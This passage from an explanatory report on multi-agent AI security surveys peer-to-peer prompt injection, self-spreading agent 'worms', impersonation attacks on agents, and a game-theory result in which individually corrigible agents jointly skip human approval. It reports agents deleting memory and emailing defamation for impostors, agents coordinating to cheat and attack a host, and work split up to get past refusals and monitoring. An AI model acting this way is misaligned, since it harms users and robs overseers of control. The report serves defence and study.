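which is everything that any of the four agents can do. If authority can only shrink, agent i can do only what lies in both sets, A_i ∩ T, so the attacker's reach never exceeds T. This holds even if the attack completely fools the planner.

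Reducing agents' authority limits what they can do for one another, but the attacker can still do harm within the job. For example, the web reader might report false delivery dates, which the mail agent would send to the purchasing manager.

### Do agents obey peers more readily than strangers?

The best-known evidence comes from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*. They tried to make agents install malware that would give an attacker remote control of a test computer. The agents ran on 18 language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the malicious command reached them by three routes:

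- **Direct:** a message to the agent contained the command.
- **Document:** an innocent user asked a question, and the agent found the command hidden in a document while looking for the answer.
- **Peer:** the agent that read the document could not run commands, so it passed the command to a second agent that could.

The command worked at least once on 17 of the 18 models by the direct route, on 15 through a document, and on all 18 through a peer agent. Each model faced six versions of the attack on each route, with up to three runs of each version. Because a single success counted a model as vulnerable, these figures make the models look almost equally vulnerable. An earlier version of the study tested 17 models with a single malicious message and found 41%, 53% and 82% of them vulnerable by the same three routes.

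The detailed results say more. The table shows how many of the six versions worked on some of the models.

| Model | Direct | Document | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (modified) | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Across all 18 models, the attack worked in about 74% of the combinations of model and version when delivered directly, 58% through a document and just over 80% through a peer agent. The peer route raised the success rate most for the models that best resisted the other two routes. GPT-4o-mini's rate could not rise because every version already worked on it.

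Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker security rules to other agents than to people. Their results fit this explanation, but the peer route differed from the others in more than the sender. On the direct and document routes, the command was surrounded by manipulative wording that demanded immediate action or told the model to disregard what it knew. On the peer route, the second agent received only the command, and its standing instructions told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The models that refused on the other routes did so because they recognised malicious intent, which the manipulative wording may have revealed. A fairer comparison would have had a person send the same bare command to the same agent.

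A smaller test by Lupinacci and colleagues also casts doubt on the idea that models simply trust their peers more. The researchers gave agents on three of the models a tool that could only check whether another computer was reachable. The direct and document attacks still worked, because the models passed the whole malicious text to the tool. The peer attack failed on all three, because the second agent picked out the address it needed and ignored the rest. If greater trust were the whole explanation, this route should have remained the most dangerous. The peer attack did work on all three when the researchers switched to a file-search tool that could also run other programs.

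The set-up was also much simpler than a careful company's would be. It had only two agents, one of which was designed to run whatever it received. No person approved the commands, nothing filtered the messages between the agents, and the standing instructions barely mentioned security. The study measured what the models did without outside protection, as intended.

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with models from 2026. Related tests suggest that newer models resist planted text better, at least when it looks malicious. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the planted instruction and finished its proper task in 77% of 200 cases. Its resistance dropped sharply when the instruction looked like an ordinary step in the work. Attacks through planted material alone succeeded in 18% of finance cases and about 65% of legal ones, where agents had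 to rely on internal notes that might contain genuine instructions from a partner in the firm. Requests from peers usually look like ordinary steps too, so they may well remain a weak point.

*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) describes the same dilemma in software projects. Agents are supposed to follow a project's documentation, and models from four families consistently complied with malicious instructions hidden in it. An agent that refused all instructions in documentation would be safer but couldn't do its job.

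### Six agents and twenty testers

Longer-lived agents with their own email accounts failed in more complicated ways in February 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six of them on separate virtual machines, with lasting memory and access to Discord, a chat service. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

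In one attack, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher later added special days with their own rules, including one on which Ash had to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time when reminded to follow these rules, but complied in every case after the researcher reworded them. It sent manipulative emails to an agent called Flux and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, without being asked.

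This could become a trust chain, since anyone who edited the document could now influence any agent that followed it. But Shapira and colleagues do not report that Flux shut down or that Jarvis obeyed the constitution, so the episode is good evidence that a compromised agent will try to extend an attacker's control, but much weaker evidence that other agents will comply.

Ash also obeyed a researcher who pretended to be its owner. When the researcher changed their Discord name to the owner's in a channel where they had already spoken, Ash compared account numbers and refused. But in a new private channel, Ash relied on the name and the tone of the conversation. It then deleted its memory files and gave the researcher administrative access. In a later test, a researcher impersonated the owner again and told Ash to spread a defamatory warning about a fictitious person. Ash emailed the warning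 to its entire mailing list.

These agents often failed to check strangers at all. One person with no connection to Ash's owner obtained a list of 124 emails by claiming to be in a hurry. Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number on request but forwarded the whole email that contained it. So the argument's first premise may exaggerate how differently agents treat peers and strangers. An attacker has little need to go through a trusted peer if the target agent obeys almost anyone who asks politely.

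The agents did better against openly malicious requests. A researcher asked one of them to post a fake system update that told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. The agent decoded the disguised instructions and refused. It also resisted more than 14 variations of another attack that relied on fake signs of authority.

Trust between agents could also help with defence. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira complied and Doug refused. When Doug read Mira's account of the request, it warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe the system. Mira promised to refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no record of the promise in Mira's memory files.

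Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and did not try to measure how common they were. They also ran the agents on OpenClaw, software that is not meant for use by several people at once, and ignored its security advice. The failures show what can happen in a loosely run system, and a well-run one should do better.

### ServiceNow's agents and Salesloft's stolen tokens

ServiceNow, which makes software for managing support requests and other office work, offers a team of AI agents called Now Assist. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that attackers could exploit Now Assist's default settings. The security company AppOmni had demonstrated the problem with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that could read and summarise support tickets and another that could also create and change records.

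Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, created a ServiceNow user who could open tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he opened a ticket with malicious instructions in its description. When an administrator later had a weaker agent process the ticket, that agent recruited a stronger one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user administrator rights and to email the contents of records to outsiders.

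The demonstration supports the premise that peers often have authority the asking agent lacks. Companies build teams this way because they want different agents to do different jobs. By default, ServiceNow also put agents that served the same chat channel in one team and made them visible to one another, often without users realising.

The case also shows that a check can trace a job back to the person who started it and still miss where a particular request came from. The agents ran with the privileges of whoever had started the conversation. That was the administrator, but the attacker had written the instruction. The case closely resembles Hardy's compiler, since the agents used the administrator's authority on behalf of someone who had none.

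AppOmni sells software that monitors agents, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the danger. But ServiceNow confirmed that the agents had behaved as intended and clarified its documentation. No attacker is known to have used the method, and the online AI Agent Index lists it as risk research rather than as an incident.

A much larger case from the same year involved real theft, but no agent deceived another. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. It held OAuth tokens, which let one service use a customer's account on another without a password. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

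The attackers used the Drift tokens in August to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts, which store customer records. In Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) first described the attack as a problem with the Salesforce connection. Two days later, they warned that it affected other services too and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the attack did not depend on any flaw in Salesforce itself.

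Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst as saying that a single stolen token gave the attackers access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The attackers also searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems.

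The Drift attack would have worked just as well against an ordinary program that held the same tokens, because nobody had to trick the chatbot, which some accounts call an AI agent. The case still illustrates two parts of the argument: Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid, regardless of who was using them, and Drift held authority delegated by hundreds of companies. It shows how much damage attackers can do with delegated authority, but it isn't evidence of how readily agents obey one another.

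### Noticing a lying scout

The main danger so far has been obeying a compromised peer, but believing one can also do harm. Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice when a source lies. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world, such as the speed of a certain route. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

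Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that averaged all the reports and another that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on the route task fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible result, and the ranking was the same in all four scenarios.

The liar was fairly easy to catch because it followed a script, had no accomplice and lied about facts that others could check. A real attacker could have a compromised agent tell the truth until a lie would do the most damage. The test also measures only whether agents believe what they are told. An agent that learned to discount a scout's reports might still carry out that scout's requests.

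Anthropic warns against simply making agents more suspicious. In its hidden-profile experiments, groups failed when they stuck to an apparent consensus instead of listening to the one member with a decisive fact. More suspicion would help agents resist the lying scout, but it would make this failure worse.

A listener can sometimes tell whether a differing report contradicts the others or adds information they lack. If three scouts say a road is open and a fourth says it is closed, at least one of them is wrong. If the fourth instead adds that a dam upstream is about to release water, all four may be right. But the fourth scout could be lying about the dam, and if no other scout can confirm the claim, the listener has to check it elsewhere.

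Anthropic notes that people don't trust everyone equally. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and people who lie risk their reputations. AI agents do not yet have comparable institutions.

### Permissions that survive a mistake

Least privilege (giving each agent only the authority its job requires) limits the damage even if an attack completely fools the model. AppOmni recommends putting ServiceNow's agents into separate teams, so that an agent that only reads tickets cannot recruit one that changes records. In the smaller experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, a tool that could only check a connection stopped the peer attack, but a search tool with more options than it needed did not.

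Operators also have to consider what a team of agents can do together. An agent that can read customer records and another that can send mail can leak the whole database if they accept each other's requests. Each looks harmless on its own because neither can both read the records and send mail.

Shrinking delegation deals with this by tying authority to the job. Hardy's remedy for the compiler is similar. It uses capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would have its own for the statistics file. A customer without access to the billing records could not have supplied a capability for them. Hardy's employer had first tried letting the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

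*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) proves that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, so an operator cannot get the same protection just by writing better lists of who may open what. Capabilities still leave a language-model agent at risk if it works for two users and holds capabilities from both, because an attacker may be able to persuade it to use the wrong one. Running a separate copy of the agent for each user would prevent this.

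Somebody also has to decide how much authority each job needs, preferably before any agent reads outside material that an attacker could use to influence the decision. The decision is easy for "mail these dates to the purchasing manager" but hard for "sort out my inbox", which might require reading, deleting or answering almost anything. Narrow permissions would make the agent constantly stop and ask, and broad ones would bring back much of the original danger.

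### Knowing who asked, and checking with someone else

A provenance record shows where information or a request came from and who has changed it since. In the four-agent example, it would let the database agent see that the request for customer records came from a public web page. *You Told Me to Do It* similarly recommends that coding agents trust documents from outside sources less than instructions from their users.

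Agents rewrite what they read, which makes an attacker's text hard to trace. The planner might turn that text into "customer list needed to check delivery dates", which would look like the planner's own sentence. A cautious system could mark everything an agent writes after reading a web page as untrusted, but for a team that uses the web all day, that would cover almost everything. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping records on a blockchain, a ledger shared among organisations that makes tampering evident. They acknowledge that such a ledger can't show whether the recorded information was true.

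Verified identities would have stopped the impostor who fooled Ash in a private channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in any conversation. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the real account or has compromised the real agent, because an identity check can show which agent sent a request but not whether that agent is still acting for its principal. The thieves who used Drift's tokens had valid credentials, and a hijacked web reader would still pass the check as the company's web reader.

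Confirmation from a second agent can help when identity checks fail, but only if the two agents' errors are independent. Suppose each agent misjudges 10% of requests. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of requests. If they rely on the same source, they may misjudge the same 10%, in which case the second agent catches none of the first one's errors.

A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents suspected a trick and checked by asking the Discord account whether it belonged to their owner. The reply confirmed that it did, but an impostor would have given the same reply. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further support. They were right that the email was a trick, but their method would have failed if the warning had been true.

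Asking a person outside the chain is often the simplest independent check. AppOmni recommends it for any ServiceNow tool that can change records or send mail. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that an approval screen may show only what the first agent intends, and not what later agents will do. It also predicts that people who face too many requests will start approving them without looking. The paper's list of threats came partly from a language model and gives no evidence of how often this happens, but showing the final action on the approval screen takes little work. In the four-agent example, a person might well approve "complete the supplier check", but probably not "send 10,000 customer records to an outside address".

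## How faults and compromises spread through a network of agents

In a trust chain, an attacker's request passes from one agent to the next. But most agents deal with several others, so a problem that reaches one agent can spread to many of them at once. How far it spreads depends mainly on how many others each affected agent deals with and how often it passes the problem on to them.

### Cascade, contagion and common cause

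In a cascade, one agent's failure puts more load on the others until they fail too. Suppose four agents each handle 80 support tickets an hour and can manage at most 100. If one stops, the other three get about 107 each and fall behind. More spare capacity would prevent this, because if each agent had started with 70 tickets an hour, the remaining three would get only about 93 each. Inspecting the tickets would not help, because nothing is wrong with them.

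Contagion occurs when a message changes the agent that receives it so that the agent sends the same kind of message to others. A planted instruction can spread this way, and so can a mistake, such as a misread price that each agent repeats as fact. The remedies are to filter messages and to isolate or clean the affected agents.

In a common-cause failure, one feature of the environment misleads many agents at once, even if the agents never communicate. If a thousand assistants read the same false web page, cutting every link between them does not correct the error. Somebody has to correct the page or give the assistants different sources.

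It can be hard to tell whether a fault spread from agent to agent or came from something the agents share. In one of the 2026 incidents described earlier, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. According to Anderson, they were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing it. This looks like contagion, but Anderson also notes that an agent would probably not have found the messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat on its task. After OpenAI cleared the first message board without noticing what it was, the agents eventually set up another. This suggests that something common to all the agents, such as their training or task, was at least partly responsible.

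### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. In the simplest model, each compromised agent reaches d others and converts each of them with probability q, so

R = dq.

With d = 3 and q = 0.3, R is 0.9. One compromised agent then leads to an average of 0.9 more at the next hop, 0.81 at the one after, and so on. Including the first agent, an outbreak averages

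1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents.

Outbreak sizes vary a lot around this average. In 34% of cases, all three contacts resist and the outbreak ends with the first agent, while a few outbreaks reach dozens of agents.

If q rises to 0.5, R is 1.5 and the sum has no limit, so an outbreak can grow until it runs out of targets. It still has a 24% chance of dying out early.

Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) give a simpler bound in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*. If each agent feeds d others and every attempt succeeds, a malicious message can compromise up to d^h agents at hop h. The table compares this bound with the expected number of newly compromised agents when d is 3.

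| Hop | Bound (q = 1) | Expected at q = 0.5 | Expected at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 243 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 58 | 0.3 |

The bound is the same whether an outbreak grows or dies out, so it is little help in deciding whether a network is safe. Sharma and colleagues themselves call it simplistic. They also define an amplification factor, the same quantity as R, and note that an attack can grow as it spreads when this factor exceeds 1.

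### What the simple model leaves out

Real networks contain loops, so a compromised agent often contacts others that are already compromised. If each compromised agent contacts three others (d = 3) and each attempt on an uncompromised agent succeeds with probability q = 0.5, an outbreak stops accelerating once a third of contacts reach agents that are already compromised, because 3 × ⅔ × 0.5 = 1. But loops also give an attack more chances to succeed against the same agent. In the model Sharma and colleagues use, an agent with k compromised neighbours becomes compromised with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. At q = 0.3, that is 30% with one such neighbour and 66% with three. The formula treats the attempts as independent, which probably overstates the danger, since an agent that has refused a message once is likely to refuse an identical copy.

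An average can also obscure the risk from a highly connected agent. Suppose nine agents each interact only with an orchestrator. The ten agents have 1.8 contacts each on average, so if a compromise passes to each contact with probability q = 0.5, the reproduction number appears to be a safe 0.9. However, a compromised orchestrator would compromise 4.5 other agents on average.

The chance of conversion may also change along the way. An agent that summarises a message can accidentally remove a malicious instruction, or reword it so that the next filter misses it. Models also vary in how well they resist, and agents can recover if someone restores them or the harmful material drops out of their memory.

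### Simulations from 2024

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early simulation, includes recovery. It put agents into random pairs for repeated chats, using LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both images and text. In each chat, one agent asked a question about an image from its album, and the other added the image to its own album. The researchers altered one image so that agents would keep selecting it and produce a particular harmful sentence when they saw it.

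In the model, a questioner that carries the image passes it on with probability β, and each carrier loses it with probability γ per round. A carrier asks the question in half its chats and keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, so R = β/(2γ). If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R is 4, and the share of albums containing the image eventually levels off at 75%. If β is at most 2γ, R is at most 1 and the image dies out.

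In a run with a million agents, nearly all produced the harmful sentence within about 31 rounds. The paper's summary describes an attack that starts with a single agent, but in this run the researchers gave the image to 1,024 agents at the start to save computation. Starting with one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds by their formula, even if every attempt succeeded and no agent recovered.

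In the same year, Lee and Tiwari showed that a prompt could make language-model agents repeat it to one another. Sharma and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner of their own attack. Another early study, Morris-II, tested email assistants on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about one in five of the emails generated by one version of the attack compromised a new assistant. At that rate, R exceeds 1 if each compromised assistant sends such emails to more than five others. The Morris-II study showed that such a worm was feasible but did not involve an outbreak on public email.

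### Ideas that agents choose to pass on

Several of these early systems stored incoming messages word for word, so the software did much of the copying. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) tested whether agents would adopt an idea and pass it on themselves.

In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers instructed one of them, which could only send messages, to spread an ideology. They counted another agent as converted only if its final notes clearly advocated the ideology. Harmless causes, such as protecting whales, spread among agents running on most of the models. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Both kinds of idea spread much less easily when the first agent could reach the others only through one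 intermediary.

In the other setting, the researchers tested whether an idea could keep spreading from agent to agent. Two agents met, took ten turns each, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written in their files. A language model repeatedly rewrote the starting messages, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. These messages got agents to pass on four actions, ranging from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files.

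How often these messages spread depended on where the agent had saved them. Agents that had added the message to their standing instructions converted their next partner 55% of the time. Those that had saved it in another file succeeded only 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought it up. Since 88% of the agents carrying the message had added it to their standing instructions, the overall rate was about 50%. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an idea tends to spread exponentially if each carrier meets more than 1/q other agents, where q is the chance of converting each one. Here, that means more than two agents.

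Nevertheless, the researchers conclude that the threat is currently limited, because it was easy to stop. A paragraph in an agent's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas made it almost immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. Some of the warned agents persuaded the agent carrying the message to delete it. Agents with work to do also spread the messages less, often because they got distracted and forgot.

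The attack also failed on a mock social network, where other posts diluted the message and agents were more suspicious. It had moderate success there only when the researchers added a conventional malicious script that overwrote an agent's instructions. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, they found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence of a very successful one.

More capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected them all.

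The experiments probably overstate the risk in some respects, because the agents in the many-hop setting had little else to do and could rewrite their own standing instructions, which made them easier to convert. They probably also understate it in others, because the method for improving the messages was basic and the researchers did not combine it with known techniques for getting past a model's refusals. Anderson also suggests caution because the ideas that would spread among real agents may be hard to reproduce in a simulation.

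OpenAI has since found similar behaviour with its own testing system, GPT-Red. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in simulated environments copied malicious instructions into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations and plans to train future models against this kind of copying.

### A bias that no message mentions

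A warning works only if the agent can recognise what it is being warned about. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of influence that has no obvious signs. Language models sometimes link things that have no apparent connection. For example, telling a small Qwen model to favour the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

The researchers put six copies of this model in a chain. They told the first to love a certain number and spread that preference. Each agent talked only to the next. Afterwards, they asked every agent for its favourite animal. They excluded the few conversations in which any agent had mentioned the target animal.

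Any conversation about numbers could change an agent's answers, so the fairest comparison is with random numbers. The ten numbers most closely linked to lions made the first agent name the lion about 20 times as often as random numbers did. The ratio fell to 5 for the third agent and 2 for the sixth. The sixth agent showed a statistically significant effect for only three of the ten animals.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In chains of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that made the first agent more truthful with numbers that made it less so. On a quiz about common misconceptions, the difference in average accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The third agent scored about 74% with either set of numbers, while the model scored 78.7% without the conversation. Talking about numbers at all therefore lowered the third agent's accuracy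 roughly ten times as much as the hidden bias did. The subtitle of *Thought Virus* originally referred to "viral misalignment", but the conference version refers to spreading subliminal biases, which fits these results better.

The messages in *Mind Viruses* could keep converting agents over many hops, but they were in plain language, so a warning or a filter could catch them. The bias in *Thought Virus* would be much harder to filter, as Anderson points out, but it weakened with each hop. The reproduction number doesn't describe this weakening well, because it counts each agent as either converted or not. Neither study found a message that was both hard to detect and able to spread without fading.

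Slower attacks have received less attention. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as an instruction that stays in an agent's memory for weeks. Such an attack could keep spreading after people have stopped looking for it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash is a well-documented example of automated systems amplifying a shock. According to a report by US market regulators, an investment firm started a program that afternoon to sell 75,000 stock index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

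High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and then began trading them with each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, which pushed the price down further. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares still traded at absurd prices over the next few minutes, some at one cent.

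This cascade did not require anyone to take control of any of the programs. However, a trader in London later pleaded guilty to manipulating this market with orders he did not intend to fill, and US authorities said he had contributed to the crash.

The selling program mistakenly treated other programs' activity as independent evidence of demand. Language-model agents could make the same mistake, for example by counting ten matching reports as ten confirmations when nine were copied from the tenth.

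Other features of the crash carry over less well. The trading programs followed narrow rules within fractions of a second, whereas language-model agents usually take seconds or minutes to act, which gives people more time to step in. But their actions can be harder to reverse. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of that day's trades, but nobody can cancel an email that contains a customer list. A single exchange could halt trading in the futures, but there may be no single way to stop agents that belong to different companies. The pause in trading gave human and automated buyers time to return, but pausing agents would not remove a malicious instruction from an agent's memory.

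### Which defences lower which term

The number of agents that a compromised agent reaches depends on how quickly it contacts others and how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose it contacts k new agents an hour for t hours, and the attack can work on a share m of them because of the models they run on. If each of those falls with probability q, then

R = k × t × m × q.

With k = 1, t = 3, m = 1 and q = 0.5, R is again 1.5. Halving any one of the four terms lowers R to 0.75, so the average outbreak reaches only 4 agents. The defences differ in which term they lower, what drawbacks they have and how they fail.

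Segmentation divides agents into groups with few links between them, which lowers k. It also limits the size of an outbreak, because one confined to a group of five can compromise at most five agents, even if every attempt succeeds. The groups need separate files and machines as well as separate message channels, because agents can pass messages through shared storage, as OpenAI's did.

Circuit breakers also lower k, but only temporarily. A breaker that trips when message traffic surges can stop a fast outbreak or a cascade, but it would miss an instruction that each agent passes on once a week. If operators restart the agents without cleaning their files, a contagion continues.

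Quarantine lowers t, so if operators isolate a compromised agent after one hour instead of three, R falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Faster forgetting has a similar effect. In one set of tests, Gu and colleagues cut the albums from ten images to two, and the share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 fell from 78% to 54%. This only delayed the outbreak, which still reached 90% by about round 23. Operators also have to clean most carriers at about the same time, because any they miss can convert the others again.

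Filters and warnings lower q. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four design changes to a six-agent system cut the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%. If each agent could reach the other five, and every success produced a new carrier, R would fall from 1.56 to 0.21. The second assumption is pessimistic, since an agent can obey an instruction without passing it on. Making agents more guarded can also make them less useful to one another. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues study this trade-off in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using simulations with one compromised agent among collaborators.

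Model diversity lowers m. It should work well against the hidden bias in *Thought Virus*, because a number linked to lions in one model may have no such link in another. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) notes that the evidence for hidden transmission so far comes from pairs of the same model, with mixed results across different models. Diversity can also help with common-cause failures if the cause is a weakness of one model. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with AI systems from a different model family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead their monitors.

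Model diversity doesn't stop an attack that works on every model in the mix. Gu and colleagues ran half their agents on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, then built an image that worked on both, and nearly all the agents became infected. Diversity also does little if the agents on a vulnerable model mostly talk to one another, since R within that group is still 1.5. And it doesn't help against a false web page that would mislead every model.

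A mix of models can also make the first compromise more likely. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of working on any one model, independently of the others. If all the agents run on one model, the attacker has a 20% chance of getting in. With three models, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 49%, although the chance that all three are vulnerable is below 1%. One well-tested model may therefore be better for a company whose main concern is theft of a database that any of its agents can read.

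## Do capable, well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group?

Developers usually test agents one at a time, so even thorough testing of a model gives limited assurance about a group of agents that run on it. Some safety properties compose, meaning that a group has the property whenever every member does. For example, if no agent in a company has any way to send mail to outside addresses, the agents can't do so together either. Others don't. In the compensation experiment described earlier, agents that each kept to a $20 limit together broke a $40 cap.

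### What tests of single agents leave out

The argument against relying on such tests is short:

1. Developers mostly test agents alone.
2. What a group does also depends on its members' incentives, the links between them and the resources they share, and tests of one agent leave these out.
3. So passing those tests does not establish that a group is safe.

The first premise has few exceptions. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent test in the system cards developers publish with new models, apart from some basic capability tests in the Claude Opus 5 card.

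People can miss a lot by looking at one agent at a time, as a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 illustrates. The hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks, then gave them to other Claude agents. According to Anderson, this got past both the agents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

The argument is about what single-agent tests establish, not how groups usually behave. These tests still provide some evidence, since an agent that readily writes malware alone will probably write it in a group too. A group can also do better than its members. If three agents each judge 80% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% if they all make the same errors. To show that groups usually do worse than their members, researchers would need a representative sample of groups, but many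 experiments so far use settings designed to provoke failures.

### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

An agent is corrigible if it accepts human correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group. The earlier *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) modelled agents that can always ask a human for supervision, but only in simpler cases.

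The proof extends a single-agent model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. The agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve or veto the action, or switch itself off. The agent and the human want the same result, but the agent is unsure what the action is worth. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. Acting at once is then worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 if the human never makes a mistake, because the human would veto the bad action. Waiting is the best choice unless the human decides wrongly more than 44% of the time.

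In symbols, with u for expected payoff, an agent is corrigible if

u(wait) ≥ max{u(act), u(off)}.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that the human makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 unit only 73% of the time. If the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible, meaning it waits for the human, exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). An agent that is confident enough about the action's value therefore won't wait.

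An agent in a group is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the other agents are off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every pure-strategy equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

In the paper's main example, agents A and B each control one advertising campaign. A marketing manager can stop either campaign, unless its agent launches it without asking. If both campaigns run, A's gets 40% of the budget and B's gets 60%. Each agent believes its own campaign would earn 0.48 if it ran alone and the other's would lose 0.48. Both σ and β are 1. The table shows what each agent expects, with A's figure first.

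| | B: launch | B: wait | B: scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: launch** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **A: wait** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **A: scrap** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own. If B scraps its campaign, A prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), and the same is true of B if A scraps its campaign. But if B waits, A prefers to launch, because waiting would let the manager run only B's campaign, which A expects to lose money. Once A launches, B prefers to launch too. The only equilibrium is for both to launch without approval, although each expects less from this than if both had waited.

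The margins are small, but the failure occurs across a range of values. By the paper's formulas, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever the expected gain and loss are equal and between 0.3 and 0.5. Each agent is individually corrigible throughout that range.

Individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group if the values of their actions add up. Whatever the other agent does then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so its preferences don't change. But a small departure from this condition can break the result. Suppose an agent values its action at 0.4, within the limit of 0.5, but the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum. Once the other agent acts, this agent's action adds 0.55, which is over the limit, so it no longer waits.

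The failure also depends on human error. An agent that waits gives the manager more options. A manager who always picked the best option could only benefit from having more of them, so neither agent would have a reason to rush, whatever it believed about the other's campaign. More reliable oversight should therefore help, at least in this model.

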